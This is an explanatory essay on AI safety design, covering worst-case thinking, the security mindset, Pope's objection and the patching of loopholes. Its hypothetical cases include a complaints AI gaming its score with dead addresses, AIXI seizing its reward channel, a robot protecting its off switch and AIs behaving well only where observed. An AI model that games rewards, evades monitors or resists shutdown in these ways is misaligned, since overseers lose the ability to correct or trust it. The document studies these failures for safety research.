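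The defender replies that a system which becomes unsafe when part A gets too far ahead of part B should detect this and suspend itself, and asks what would otherwise keep it safe. A third person points out that the commenter had called the situation unlikely but hadn't called it safe. So the two sides disagree about whether a low probability justifies leaving a known weakness in place. If checking the gap between A and B has little downside, the threshold calculation supports the defender even if the commenter is right about the probability, but the probability matters again if the check would severely impair the system.

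### Different reasons for assuming the worst

People may have different reasons for telling designers to assume the worst. Buck Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, distinguishes several that he thinks researchers often confuse. Each reason calls for a different answer to the objection that a danger is far-fetched.

| Reason to assume the worst | Example | Answer to "that is far-fetched" |
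|---|---|---|
| Something is searching for your weak points | A misaligned AI looks for a harmful plan that ten human checkers will miss | The plan is odd, but a powerful search is selecting for plans like it |
| Most of the possible results are bad | Training doesn't aim at a misaligned model, but most of the models it could produce may be misaligned | It isn't far-fetched, and we should discuss how common bad results are |
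| You want a solution that works everywhere | Cryptographers suppose that an eavesdropper reads every message | Perhaps, but a solution to the hard case will also work in easier ones |
| Your work matters most if things go badly | Someone who thinks disaster unlikely prepares for worse conditions than they expect | It is unlikely, but that is where extra effort does the most good |
| Many unlikely failures add up | A terrorist joins the people labelling the training data | It probably won't happen, but it is still worth preventing |

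Shlegeris reports Mary Phuong's suggestion to divide such reasons into two groups. The first two rows are reasons to believe that things will go badly. The others are mostly reasons to work on bad cases without expecting them. So if an engineer closes the dead-address loophole for the sake of a general solution, a test in which the AI misses those addresses doesn't show that the engineer was wrong.

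Shlegeris admits that he has confused the first two reasons. A misaligned AI will look for any remaining way through its training, so blocking only some of them achieves little. But training isn't designed to produce a misaligned model, so the chance of getting one depends on how common such models are among those it might produce. He argues that if half of those models were aligned, the chance of getting an aligned one would be 50%.

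The dead-address loophole falls between these cases. Nobody designed the training procedure to defeat the engineer, but it reinforces whatever raises the score, including this loophole. Training therefore acts as an opponent even if the AI has no hostile aims, but only for loopholes that bring reward during training.

The last row of the table follows from the same formula as repeated attempts. If a system has a hundred independent ways to fail, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. An engineer who dismisses each of them as too unlikely would miss that the system will probably fail.

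### An AI that gets better, or worse

Scott Garrabrant's *Robustness to Scale* (2018) gives a reason that none of those rows quite captures. A design may still be in use after the AI becomes more capable than the design was made for. A design is robust to scaling up if its safety doesn't depend on the AI being too weak. One way to check is to ask whether the design would still be safe if the AI fully maximised whatever it is optimising for. In Garrabrant's example, an AI's restrictions mean that the best remaining way to reach its goal also has a side effect its designers like. A more capable version finds a way around the restrictions, and the side effect disappears.

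Garrabrant expects this to happen in practice. He believes AI is at an early point on an S-shaped curve of ability, so large differences could appear quickly. Unlike Shlegeris's cryptographer, who can assume there is an eavesdropper without believing in one, Garrabrant relies on a forecast. His argument would be weaker if progress were slow and easy to follow.

The effect on q can be large. Suppose a company will replace its complaints system twice without revisiting the permission to edit records. If the three models independently have a 2%, 10% and 40% chance of finding the loophole, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.98 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 47%. An estimate based on the first model alone would be 2%, which is below the 5% threshold. The company could wait and close the loophole later, but only if somebody remembers to check it before each replacement.

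Garrabrant also describes two kinds of failure that the assumption doesn't cover. One occurs when a design isn't robust to scaling down, meaning that it works only if the AI is clever enough. For example, suppose an AI takes only the actions that it predicts people would approve of. If its predictions are poor, the errors may multiply until it is pursuing an almost random goal. A planner who thinks only about what a brilliant AI would find could easily miss this.

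A system is robust to relative scale if its safety doesn't depend on two of its parts being about equally able. If one part suggests plans and another looks for problems in them, improving only the first may produce plans that exploit the second's weaknesses. This is the same problem as the gap between A and B in the exchange about the Omni Test. Garrabrant says that robustness is very difficult and that we may have to depend on systems without it, in which case we should be aware of this and not push them too far.

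### Does the rule condemn every design?

Designers who must reject anything that could fail in the worst case may have nothing left to build. In the discussion of *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, one commenter expected most worst-case assumptions to make the problem "entirely impossible". The commenter thought nobody could make a language model fully robust to adversaries with the techniques of the time, or even robust to a fairly restricted adversary while keeping it accurate. The commenter was more optimistic that well-chosen assumptions based on evidence would keep holding as AI improves.

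Others answer that worst cases are often easier to analyse, because one situation dominates and the rest can be ignored. The commenter replies that being easy to analyse is not the same as being easy to satisfy. Let f(θ, x) measure how well design θ does in situation x. The worst result can never be better than the average:

min f(θ, x) ≤ E[f(θ, x)],

where the minimum and the average run over all situations x. A design that is good enough in the worst case is therefore also good enough on average, but a design that is good enough on average may fail badly somewhere. The best possible worst-case design may still be unacceptable.

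One reply is to demand less in the worst case. No forecaster can predict coin flips that an opponent chooses, but over many flips a forecaster can do almost as well as the better of "always heads" and "always tails". The reply's proponent hopes that "the robot doesn't deliberately kill you" is a similarly reasonable demand, but concedes that nobody yet knows whether it is feasible. Another suggestion is to design for a chosen percentile, as engineers do when they require a website to answer 99% of requests within a set time. That suits slow web pages better than catastrophes, since the remaining 1% may contain all the harm. Designers can also assume the worst about one part of a problem and rely on evidence for the rest. The first commenter tried this in earlier research and found the resulting method too brittle in practice because its statistical assumptions were unreasonable.

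Applying such standards too early can also do harm. A commenter on *Robustness to Scale* imagines someone who drops a clever but flawed idea because it doesn't scale, when a more experienced person could have fixed it. Researchers can require a system to meet these standards before deploying it without requiring the same of every idea they study.

The strength of the objection depends on which of Shlegeris's reasons a planner relies on. A planner looking for a general solution can drop a pessimistic assumption if it turns out to make the problem impossible, as Shlegeris allows. But a planner facing an AI that searches for weak points can't drop it, because the AI will search just as hard even if no defence is possible.

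The threshold calculation partly answers the question, because it shows that planning on the assumption doesn't require closing every loophole. If closing the dead-address loophole cost 150 and the expected harm from a system certain to find it were 100, the company should leave it open. It would then be accepting a known risk, without relying on the AI to miss the loophole.

This answer fails when the possible harm is very large. Suppose that L is 1,000,000, a is still 0.1, nobody can close the loophole, and the whole system is worth 1,000 to the company. Deploying the system makes sense only if q is below 1%. A company that deploys it is relying on the AI to miss a loophole that people have already found, and would need strong evidence that it will.

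## Does the comparison with computer security hold?

Designers of ciphers and secure software have long had to decide what they can assume an opponent doesn't know. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher must not depend on secrecy, so that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, that a cipher's security must depend only on the choice of its keys and that designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. The mathematician Claude Shannon expressed the same idea as "the enemy knows the system".

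Designers who follow the principle may still keep a design secret, as long as it would remain secure if it leaked. A key is small and its owner can easily change it, while a design is large, shared by many people and expensive to replace.

An engineer who hides a loophole from an AI is relying on the wrong kind of secret. If the engineer deletes every document about dead addresses from the complaints system's training data, the AI might still work out the trick from what it knows about email, and a conspicuous gap in the data could even be a hint. Cryptographers can calculate how hard a key is to guess. A random 128-bit key, for example, has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. Nobody can calculate this for a loophole that the AI might reach in a few steps of ordinary reasoning. The engineer also can't replace the loophole once it is known, as they could replace a leaked key, because it depends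 on how email works.

### Failing to break your own design

Kerckhoffs's principle is about what an attacker knows, but a designer also has to judge what an attacker could find. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998) remarked in *Crypto-Gram* that anyone, even a clueless amateur, can create a cipher that he himself can't break, but that it is hard to create one that nobody else can break after years of analysis. In a later post about the remark, *Schneier's Law*, he acknowledges that Charles Babbage had noticed something similar in 1864. Schneier's own point is that people treat their failure to break their own cipher as evidence that it is secure.

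An amateur's failure to break his own cipher is very weak evidence that it is secure. Suppose that one amateur cipher in a hundred is secure, and that an amateur would notice the flaw in an insecure one 10% of the time. If he finds no flaw in his own cipher, the probability that it is secure rises from 1% to about 1.1%. If experts who would notice 99% of such flaws find none, the probability rises to about 50%. This is why Schneier says that the strength of Twofish, a cipher he helped to design, lies in its analysis. His team spent over 1,000 hours analysing it, including breaking simplified versions.

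A short review by experts isn't enough either. In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier describes a client with no training in cryptography who wanted to design his own cipher. Schneier's firm broke it in a day. The client fixed it, and the firm broke the new version in two days. Schneier also tells of a cryptographer who grew tired of such exchanges with an amateur. He put three envelopes on the table, each containing an attack on the latest version. He told the amateur to read one and not come back until he had found the other two attacks, and the amateur never came back.

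Schneier's remark implies that if the engineers find no loophole in the complaints system in a week, that is mostly evidence of how well they search. The usual remedy is to ask better reviewers, but this works only if they are roughly as good as the attackers. If the attacker could be a superhuman AI, perhaps no human reviewer is good enough.

### One design that works, or one that survives every attack

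A bridge builder needs to find one design that stays up. A cipher designer needs to find one that survives every attack an opponent could find. If d is a design and a is an attack, the two tasks are to show that

there is a d such that d works, and

there is a d such that, for every a, d survives a.

A bridge must withstand many kinds of weather and a secure system many kinds of attack, but only the attacks are chosen to target a weak point. One successful attack is enough to show that a system is insecure, while even a thousand failed attacks don't establish that the next will fail.

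Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* opens with a number puzzle that shows how rare the exceptions can be. The number 4 uses only the digits 0 and 1 in bases 2, 3 and 4. The smallest number above 1 that does so in bases 2 to 5 is 82,000. Someone who checked every number from 2 to 80,000 would find no example and might reasonably conclude that none exists.

MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue that Yudkowsky wrote between a philanthropist and a security professional, has an example with much larger numbers. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10^2400 possible inputs. Suppose that 10^100 of them make it misbehave. At a billion random inputs per second, the first bad one would take about 10^2291 seconds to arrive, far longer than the universe has existed, but an attacker who understands the program may find one in an afternoon.

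Real systems are rarely secure against every attack. Apart from special cases such as the one-time pad, which uses up a random key as long as the message, engineers usually settle for making an attack cost more than any likely attacker can pay. They can estimate this cost because they know roughly what computers and experts cost, but they can't estimate it for an AI that finds methods nobody has thought of.

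### The programmer who expects the attacker to give up

Amateurs who invent their own ciphers sometimes arrive at a scheme called Fast XOR. The programmer picks a password, repeats it until it is as long as the message, and combines the two with XOR, an operation that compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The result looks random. But XOR undoes itself, so

message XOR password = ciphertext, and

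message XOR ciphertext = password.

Suppose the password has eight characters and the attacker correctly guesses that the message starts with "Dear Sir", which also has eight. Combining this guess with the first eight characters of the ciphertext reveals the whole password. Even without a guess, the attacker can combine ciphertext characters that are eight places apart. Both were encrypted with the same password character, which cancels out, leaving a mixture of two message characters that shows the patterns of ordinary language.

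According to MIRI, the inventor of such a cipher may say, when asked what could go wrong, that the encryption is so strong that a user who loses the password could never recover the data. He pictures an attacker who looks at the random characters and gives up, and he hasn't tried to examine the cipher as a determined attacker would.

The engineer who thinks "it will never think of that" is making the same mistake. He or she pictures an AI that learns to write honest answers, gets 70% and stops looking. To correct this picture, the engineer can assume that a superhuman AI finds every strategy humans can find, and ask what he or she would try next if raising the score were all that mattered. One answer is the dead address, which the engineer found without much effort.

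### Blocking attacks and removing assumptions

MIRI distinguishes two skills in security work. Ordinary paranoia means imagining attacks and blocking them. The full security mindset also means looking for the assumptions a system's safety depends on, and redesigning the system to need fewer of them.

An ordinarily paranoid programmer who worries that somebody will read a website's password file might encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere on the disk. He might then encrypt that key too, and continue until he has seven keys in seven places. If an attacker had an independent 10% chance of finding each key, the chance of finding all seven would be one in ten million. But an attacker who has found two of the keys has probably found a bug that lets him read the whole disk. If there is a 5% chance of such a bug, the chance of losing all seven keys is at least 5%. The code that hides the extra keys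 also gives the attacker more places to look for bugs.

A programmer with the security mindset tries not to rely on the assumption that nobody can read the file. The standard solution is to store a one-way hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. When a user types a password, the website computes its hash and compares it with the stored one. An attacker who reads the file still has nothing that the website would accept. The programmer should still protect the file as a second line of defence, in case the hash function has an undiscovered flaw.

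Another of the dialogue's examples closely resembles the engineer's dead address. Companies often sent out email from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, assuming that replies would go nowhere. Then a man registered the domain and began to receive them, including bounced messages that contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. An ordinarily paranoid programmer might have considered this attack and judged it too unlikely to bother with. One with the security mindset would have asked whether the company had to depend on replies going nowhere. The company could have used an address it controlled, and nobody would have needed to foresee the attack.

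The developers of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, treat any bug that might crash the system as a critical security hole, even if nobody can see how an attacker would exploit it. A crash shows that they were wrong about how their code behaves, and they may be wrong about other things it does. The Omni Test relies on similar reasoning.

In the complaints system, rejecting addresses that bounce would be ordinary paranoia. The underlying assumption is that customers who don't reply are satisfied. The company could drop this assumption by phoning a random sample of all customers who complained and asking whether the answer had helped. The AI would then gain nothing by using dead addresses or marking complaints as duplicates. The new score depends on other assumptions, such as that the AI can't influence which customers the company phones or what they say. These may be safer than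 the old one, but the engineer has less reason for confidence than the programmer who uses a hash. Cryptographers have studied for decades how hard hashes are to reverse, and nobody has a comparable theory of how hard it is to cheat a score.

Some readers of the dialogue think that the security mindset is just more paranoia, not a separate skill. The dialogue also calls the boundary between them fuzzy. The advice to remove assumptions doesn't depend on whether the two are separate. But having fewer assumptions isn't always better, because, as MIRI points out, two true assumptions are better than one false one.

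### An optimizer that bears no malice

The attackers described so far were people who wanted to break in, while the complaints system is not trying to harm its designers. MIRI argues that the comparison can still hold because optimization matters more than having an adversary. A system is hard to secure when something systematically selects for the unusual states in which it fails, whatever the reason.

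AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of a general agent, is the standard example. It considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the policy π that maximises

E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ | π],

where r₁ is the reward it receives at the first step and rₙ the reward at the last. AIXI would need unlimited computing power, so nobody can build it. The reward is a number that arrives through an input channel, much like the signal from a camera. Hutter imagined that the agent's creators would control this channel and use it to train the agent. Nick Hay, one of his students, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking control of the channel itself.

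Suppose that the reward at each step is at most 1, that the programmers give 0.6 on average, and that AIXI will run for 1,000 steps. Obeying them then has an expected total reward of 600. Suppose also that taking over the reward channel would take 100 steps without reward and succeed with probability p. AIXI would get the full reward for the remaining 900 steps if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. The takeover therefore has an expected reward of 900p, so AIXI will attempt it if p is above two thirds. If AIXI ran for only 200 steps, it would obey, because the takeover would be worth at most 100 and obedience 120.

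AIXI would be working exactly as defined, because the sum it maximises doesn't depend on who sets the rewards. This calculation doesn't involve any desire to harm the programmers.

Designers can also overlook the best way to reach a goal they like. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, once suggested that an AI which wanted to get better at compressing its sensory data would do science and create art, since both reveal patterns. Such an AI could do much better by building a device that repeatedly shows it encrypted streams of zeros and then reveals the key. Each time, data that had looked random would compress to almost nothing. An AI with that goal has much more reason to look for this strategy than a designer who hopes for science and art.

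These arguments are convincing about AIXI and Schmidhuber's imaginary agent because each agent's goal is part of its definition. They don't show that training a real system on a score produces an agent that wants the score.

### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, objected to the comparison with security in a 2023 reply to Yudkowsky. He argues that most fields aren't like computer security, and that machine learning is so unlike any other field that intuitions from other fields are a poor guide to it. He adds that nobody would recommend the security mindset for raising children, even though this is the one case in which we know how a general intelligence acquires its values.

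His main argument is that usually no intelligence is looking for flaws in the methods researchers use to train an AI to have good values. If a security filter blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers will study it, find the other 1% and use nothing else, so it will soon block almost none. But if a training technique produces an AI with good values 99% of the time, it will still do so next year. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, doesn't study the technique and change its own tendencies to defeat it. Pope therefore considers such a technique very close to a full solution. He expects developers could get closer still by training several models and having them check one another.

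Pope agrees that a model faces adversaries once it is in use. Some users of ChatGPT worked hard to make it break its rules, and clever ones succeeded. But he points out that the users were the ones searching for weaknesses, and that ChatGPT didn't steer ordinary conversations towards situations in which it would misbehave. He also doesn't think that good values require resistance to every possible input. Torture or starvation might make almost anyone do wrong, but we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. He instead judges people and AIs by whether they try to avoid situations that would corrupt them.

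Pope also thinks researchers can't test alignment ideas as clearly as ciphers. If an attacker reads a secret message, everybody agrees the cipher has failed. In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed giving advanced machines a basic drive to make people happy, using simpler machines that had learned to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Pope doubts Hibbard's plan would work, but he doesn't think this reply refutes it. The reply depends on the assumption that training on a reward produces an agent that maximises the reward, whereas Pope thinks rewards shape an agent's habits of thought in ways that depend on the details of training.

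He concedes that if alignment failed badly enough, the misaligned AI would be a hostile intelligence, and the security mindset would then be appropriate. But he denies that this possibility makes today's work on values adversarial, because an AI that doesn't exist yet can't look for flaws in the training that might produce it.

How reassuring the 99% is depends on whether it measures the share of training runs that produce an AI with good values or the share of situations in which a model behaves well. In the second case, a model that answers a million complaints would misbehave 10,000 times, even if nobody were looking for its weaknesses. Pope's argument shows that a failure rate won't grow because an enemy is adapting, but not that the rate is low enough for a system that gets many chances to fail.

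### Pressure without an enemy

Several people have replied to Pope, or to sceptics like him, that training can put pressure on a safety measure even though no one intends to defeat it. One commenter describes training as a search through possible programs for one that does well on the chosen data and objective. Pope and the commenter agree that this search involves no intent to deceive, and that a misaligned AI would have such intent. They disagree about how many choices of data and objective lead to an AI with good values. The commenter thinks few do, so designers need the security mindset to choose correctly. Pope thinks large pretrained models have already brought great progress. He notes that with more pretraining, language models become more likely to learn the grammatical rule behind a set of examples and less likely to learn a shortcut that happens to fit them.

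According to a second reply, a safety assumption can fail only by being false, unlike a lock, which an attacker can force. But a learning system is meant to find out what is true, so the better it learns, the more likely it is to discover that an assumption is false. The designers then wish their system were less capable, as they would with an opponent.

This reply goes too far if it covers every assumption. As one critic points out, a nuclear reactor built on false assumptions can fail without understanding anything. An AI may also notice that an assumption is false and do nothing about it, or tell its operators. The reply works best where the system's success depends on the assumption being false. Suppose a company trains an AI to write software, rewards it for fast programs and penalises every security hole that reviewers find. If leaving out a check makes a program faster, the highest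 rewards go to programs with holes that the reviewers missed. Training will then reinforce those holes, although neither the AI nor anyone else has set out to deceive the reviewers.

The company's own choices can have the same effect. Suppose that with Pope's technique, one training run in a hundred produces a complaints system that cheats. If the company trains one model, the chance that it deploys a cheating model is 1%. If it trains 50 and deploys the one with the highest score, the chance is much higher. Cheating raises the score, so it will deploy one that cheats if there are any among the 50, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. The technique still works 99% of the time, as Pope says, but the company has selected for its failures by choosing the highest score.

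Selection raises the risk only because cheats score higher. If bad values had no effect on the score, choosing the best of 50 models would leave the risk at 1%. If the company had chosen by a measure on which cheats do worse, such as the phone survey, the risk would be far below 1%. So whether optimization undermines a safety technique depends on whether the technique's failures raise the score. This claim is narrower than the claim that all optimization is adversarial, but developers can check it in each case by asking how an AI with the wrong values would score.

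### Shaping an AI's values and restraining an AI

Measures that shape an AI's values therefore face a different kind of search from measures that restrain an AI whose values are in doubt. Some measures fall between the two, because the search comes from users or from the company's own selection.

| Measure | What may search for its flaws | What happens to a 99% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training an AI to want customers to get help | Training, if a flaw raises the reward | It lasts, except for flaws that raise the reward |
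| Deploying the highest-scoring of many models | The company's own selection | It falls as the company compares more models, if failures score higher |
| Blocking harmful requests | Users | It falls as users adapt |
| Testing a finished model for bad aims | The model, if it has bad aims and knows about the tests | It may not hold for the models that matter |
| Limiting what an AI of doubtful values can do | The AI, if its values are bad | It may not hold for the AIs that matter |

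Pope is mostly right about the first row. Developers can measure how often a training method produces the wrong values and improve the method by trial and error, as engineers do in other fields, so long as people can recognise the failures and the failures don't earn reward. The method doesn't need to survive every imaginable attack. The last two rows are close to ordinary computer security. If a safeguard is needed at all, the AI has a reason to get past it, and the planner should expect the AI to find any way past it that people can find.

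Yudkowsky would make much the same distinction. His advice on the Omni Test puts an AI's values first and barriers second. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* adds that designers shouldn't let an AI search a domain unless its values are good enough for them to accept whatever it finds there. Pope also wants researchers to avoid creating hostile intelligences, and he says that he and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how hard this is.

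A developer will often use both kinds of measure without knowing whether the first has worked. Suppose that training produces good values 99% of the time, and that the restraints stop 99% of harmful actions in tests. The overall risk is one in ten thousand only if the restraints work equally well against an AI that is trying to get past them. The tests didn't measure this, because nearly all the models tested had good values and the restraints were stopping accidents. If an AI that tries to get past the restraints always succeeds, the overall risk is one in a hundred, and the restraints have not reduced it at all. The developer could get a more relevant figure by paying skilled people to attack the restraints, as Schneier's clients did with their ciphers, but it would still be too optimistic if the AI were better at finding attacks than those people.

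## Why not block each loophole as it is found?

An engineer who discovers the dead-address loophole will probably want to forbid it and move on. The engineer might deduct 50 points whenever the AI changes a customer's address to one that bounces. A rule or penalty that blocks one known loophole is called a patch. Programmers fix ordinary bugs this way, and the bugs usually stay fixed.

A patch removes one strategy, but the AI goes on searching for a high score. Let U(x) be the score of strategy x, let B be the set of strategies that the patch covers, and let P be the penalty. The AI now maximises

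U′(x) = U(x) − P if x is in B, and U′(x) = U(x) otherwise.

If P is large enough, the AI avoids everything in B and chooses the best strategy outside it. Strategies similar to the old one often share what made it attractive, so the new choice may be a variant that barely escapes the penalty. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that designers should expect this whenever they try to exclude bad behaviour one class at a time.

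With the penalty in place, the complaints system could change a customer's address to a working mailbox that nobody reads, so messages wouldn't bounce. The engineer might then forbid all changes to addresses. But the score counts only replies that arrive within a week, so the system could end every answer with "please wait eight days before replying". This trick isn't much like using a dead address. The AI takes the best strategy left, which will be similar to the old one only if the best strategies are similar to each other.

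Suppose that honest answers score 60 and that ten loopholes have different scores, from 80 to 100. An AI that finds all ten uses the highest-scoring one. Each time engineers block the loophole it is using, it switches to the next best. After nine patches it uses the last loophole, which scores 80 and still beats honest answers. The engineers have blocked 90% of the loopholes, but the AI misbehaves as often as before. Its score has fallen from 100 to 80, which may look like progress towards honest work.

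Patching loopholes works better against an AI that misses some of them. The table compares an AI that finds every loophole with one that has an independent 30% chance of finding each.

| Loopholes still open | Chance of misbehaviour if the AI finds each one 30% of the time | Chance of misbehaviour if the AI finds them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% |
| 3 | 66% | 100% |
| 1 | 30% | 100% |
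| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Designers who plan on the assumption use the last column for every known loophole, including any they have left open because it is awkward to close. Even if they closed all ten, an unnoticed eleventh worth 75 would beat honest answers.

### When does a new loophole replace the old one?

Arbital illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. Its programmers are lucky, because they can see its plans in advance and can still edit its goals. At first the AI tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers add a 100-point penalty for doing so. It then considers cocaine, so they extend the penalty to all other prohibited drugs. Next, it plans to invent a drug that the penalty doesn't cover.

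The programmers eventually define and penalise the forcible use of any mind-altering drug. The AI plans to build a separate machine that administers heroin, then to pay humans to do it, and then to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily. A penalty for persuading people seems to work, and the AI goes back to the garbage. Later, when it is too capable for anyone to edit its goals against its will, it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce huge amounts of natural opiates.

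Every patch in this story works when the programmers add it. Problems return only when the AI can think of more options, so a period without problems after the latest patch is weak evidence that the list of penalties is complete. Arbital concedes that the story might end well if the AI always checked new plans with its users and never deceived them. But people would then be relying much more on the AI's honesty and willingness to ask than on the penalties.

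The argument has three preconditions. The AI must choose strategies by their consequences, or by some other search in which the reason for choosing one strategy is also a reason for choosing a similar one. The domain must be rich enough that designers can't list every relevant variant of a strategy. And the designers must lack an exact definition of what they value in that domain.

Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition. The centre lies on four of the eight winning lines, each corner on three and each side square on two. If we forbid a player to take the centre, we can check that none of the eight remaining squares lies on as many lines, so the patch will hold.

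Chess fails the third condition. People can't list all the winning moves, but they can define checkmate exactly, so nobody has to keep patching a program's definition of winning. A bad chess program could still show the same pattern on a small scale. If it kept moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some strange reason, forbidding that might make it move the queen to the left edge.

Outside games, exact definitions are hard to find. "Poisonous" is one word, but the boundary between poisonous and harmless molecules is extremely complicated. "Make people happy, but not in a worthless way" also sounds like a short instruction, because the listener fills in what "worthless" means. If designers could give an AI everything that people mean by "worthless", this one instruction would replace all the patches. According to Arbital, a set of examples labelled by humans probably would not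 convey that meaning.

A commenter on the entry agrees with most of this but doesn't expect the problem to arise in practice. The commenter thinks a system that maximises X minus a few improvised penalties is so obviously doomed that reasonable people won't build one and will instead look for designs that don't maximise an explicit definition at all. A defender of the entry replies that even an AI designed to take actions people approve of will probably turn out to maximise something over a rich set of options, once somebody works out the details. The commenter may be right about the final goals people give advanced AI, but developers in 2026 still train AI with explicit scores and close loopholes as they find them.

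### Prohibitions and tax law

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell applies a similar argument to a robot that fetches coffee. The robot has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee while it is off. The logician Moshe Vardi proposed giving the robot the goal of fetching the coffee without disabling the switch. Russell replies that the robot could leave the switch working but stop people from reaching it, by surrounding it with a moat full of piranhas or zapping anyone who came near.

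Russell compares such prohibitions to tax law, which people have failed for thousands of years to make free of loopholes. His "loophole principle" is that if a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to bring something about, humans generally cannot write prohibitions that stop it from doing that or something effectively equivalent.

The principle is hard to refute because, if a prohibition held, Russell's supporters could say that the machine wasn't "sufficiently intelligent". But tax law suggests that human intelligence is already sufficient to get around prohibitions in at least one rich domain. *Hacking the Tax Code* describes thousands of lawyers and accountants who examine every line of the law for weaknesses, and cites estimates that American companies avoided nearly $200 billion of tax in 2017. It also points out that lobbyists get some loopholes inserted deliberately, so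 not every loophole is evidence that laws are hard to write. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likens a company that influences the legal process to an AI that tampers with the source of its own rewards.

A government can tolerate some tax loopholes because it needs only most of the revenue and can amend the law the next year. Patching may be good enough for an AI too, if the remaining loopholes do small and reversible harm. It is a poor way to protect an off switch, because an AI that exploits one loophole could prevent any further patches.

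Instead of chasing individual schemes, legislators can also pass general anti-avoidance rules, which let the authorities disregard arrangements whose main purpose is to avoid tax. The drawback of these rules is their uncertainty. *Does the Use of General Anti-Avoidance Rules to Combat Tax Avoidance Breach Principles of the Rule of Law?* notes that uncertain rules attract criticism because people can't tell what the law requires, although even the most specific rules leave borderline cases. The equivalent for an AI would be a penalty for anything that a judge considers a loophole. This would cover tricks that nobody had listed, but it would also reward the AI for finding tricks that the judge doesn't recognise.

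Russell's remedy is to make the taxpayer want to pay, or the AI want to defer to humans. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) similarly argues that sanctions will fail against an AI whose goal is to make as much profit as the law allows, and considers whether an AI could instead regard the law as binding. Nobody yet knows how to make an AI do this. It would also be hard to confirm that an AI did, because one that only behaved lawfully could look the same, and AI agents tend to find ways to do well on a test without doing what it is meant to measure.

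### Cleverness is not enough

A parent told a child to put the tablet down. The child put it on the table and kept watching the film. The child had to be clever enough to notice the second meaning, but a child who was ready to stop watching would have had no reason to use it.

*Loopholes*, a set of three psychological studies, found that people exploit loopholes most often with equals and with those who have authority over them, and that people reliably distinguish using a loophole from both obeying and refusing. In the third study, participants expected others to use loopholes most when their goals conflicted with the other person's and openly refusing would have bad consequences for them. These predictions may differ from what people actually do.

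A patch makes one violation less worthwhile but leaves the conflict of goals in place. Participants in the third study said a person would look for a loophole under these conditions. The comparison with machines is limited because the child understood what the parent wanted and pretended not to, whereas the complaints system can arrive at "please wait eight days" without understanding what the engineer meant.

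In a 2011 forum discussion, *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?*, someone replied that an AI that maximises utility will regard rules as obstacles to overcome. This describes rules enforced from outside well, such as an auditor's power to shut the system down, but it is less accurate for a penalty inside the AI's own goal. An AI that loses 50 points for a bounced address prefers to avoid bounced addresses. It uses the unread mailbox because nothing in its goal counts against that.

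Designers can therefore ask whether the AI's goal is wrong or the AI has access to something it shouldn't have. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) draws a similar distinction between flawed rewards and flawed environments. A flawed reward generally requires changing what the AI is rewarded for, while a flawed environment usually requires a bug fix or a stricter limit. The boundary is fuzzy because some loopholes, such as the dead addresses, can be closed either way. Withdrawing the permission to edit records fixes the environment, while the telephone survey fixes the reward and would also make the eight-day trick pointless.

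### Can an AI learn from its patches?

Imagine a cleaning robot that rushes through its work and breaks a white vase. Its designers forbid it to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one. They forbid that too, and it breaks a red one. A better robot would treat the rules as examples and look for what they have in common. After two or three, it might conclude that it shouldn't break vases at all.

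Some learning of this kind happens even with a single patch, because "white vase" has to cover white vases of every shape, in every room and in any light. The hope is that enough varied patches would let an AI infer rules nobody had written, such as a rule against imprisoning small children. People do something like this when, for example, a child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he is allowed to break the other merchandise.

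One reason for optimism is that neural networks often learn simple rules that carry over to new examples, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. But the simpler rule is sometimes wrong. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, "reward comes when somebody presses the button" may be simpler than any accurate description of what those people value. An AI that learned the simpler rule might try to control the button.

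Patches have a similar weakness when used as examples for the AI to learn from. Designers patch only the loopholes they have noticed, so every patch fits both the rule "don't do what the designers would object to" and the rule "don't do what the designers would notice". An AI that learned the second rule would behave well after each patch but would still use any loophole it expected to stay hidden. To teach the difference, designers would need examples of misbehaviour that the AI expected nobody to see. They could get some by secretly auditing actions that the AI had reason to think were unobserved, though an AI that learned about the audits might expect more of them.

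### Making a loophole cost more than compliance

Critics of the patching argument accept that people can usually think of a loophole in any short list of rules, so one patch isn't enough. But they say this doesn't show that the AI's chance of success stays high however many patches designers add. If a first constraint cut the chance of an AI taking over the world from 99% to 90%, and a second cut it to 80%, adding constraints would look more like debugging than a hopeless exercise. Even a very capable AI has limits, and some constraints make a task enormously harder.

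The critics add that designers can leave a loophole open if they make it worth less to the AI than some harmless alternative. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible. It could make a million in its factory, or try to take over the world and make 10^20. Even if the takeover had only a one-in-a-billion chance of success, it would produce 10^11 paperclips on average, 100,000 times as many as the factory. Suppose instead that the AI's goal is to make one million paperclips, with no credit for any more. If the factory reaches this goal 99% of the time, the AI would choose a takeover only if it were more than 99% likely to succeed.

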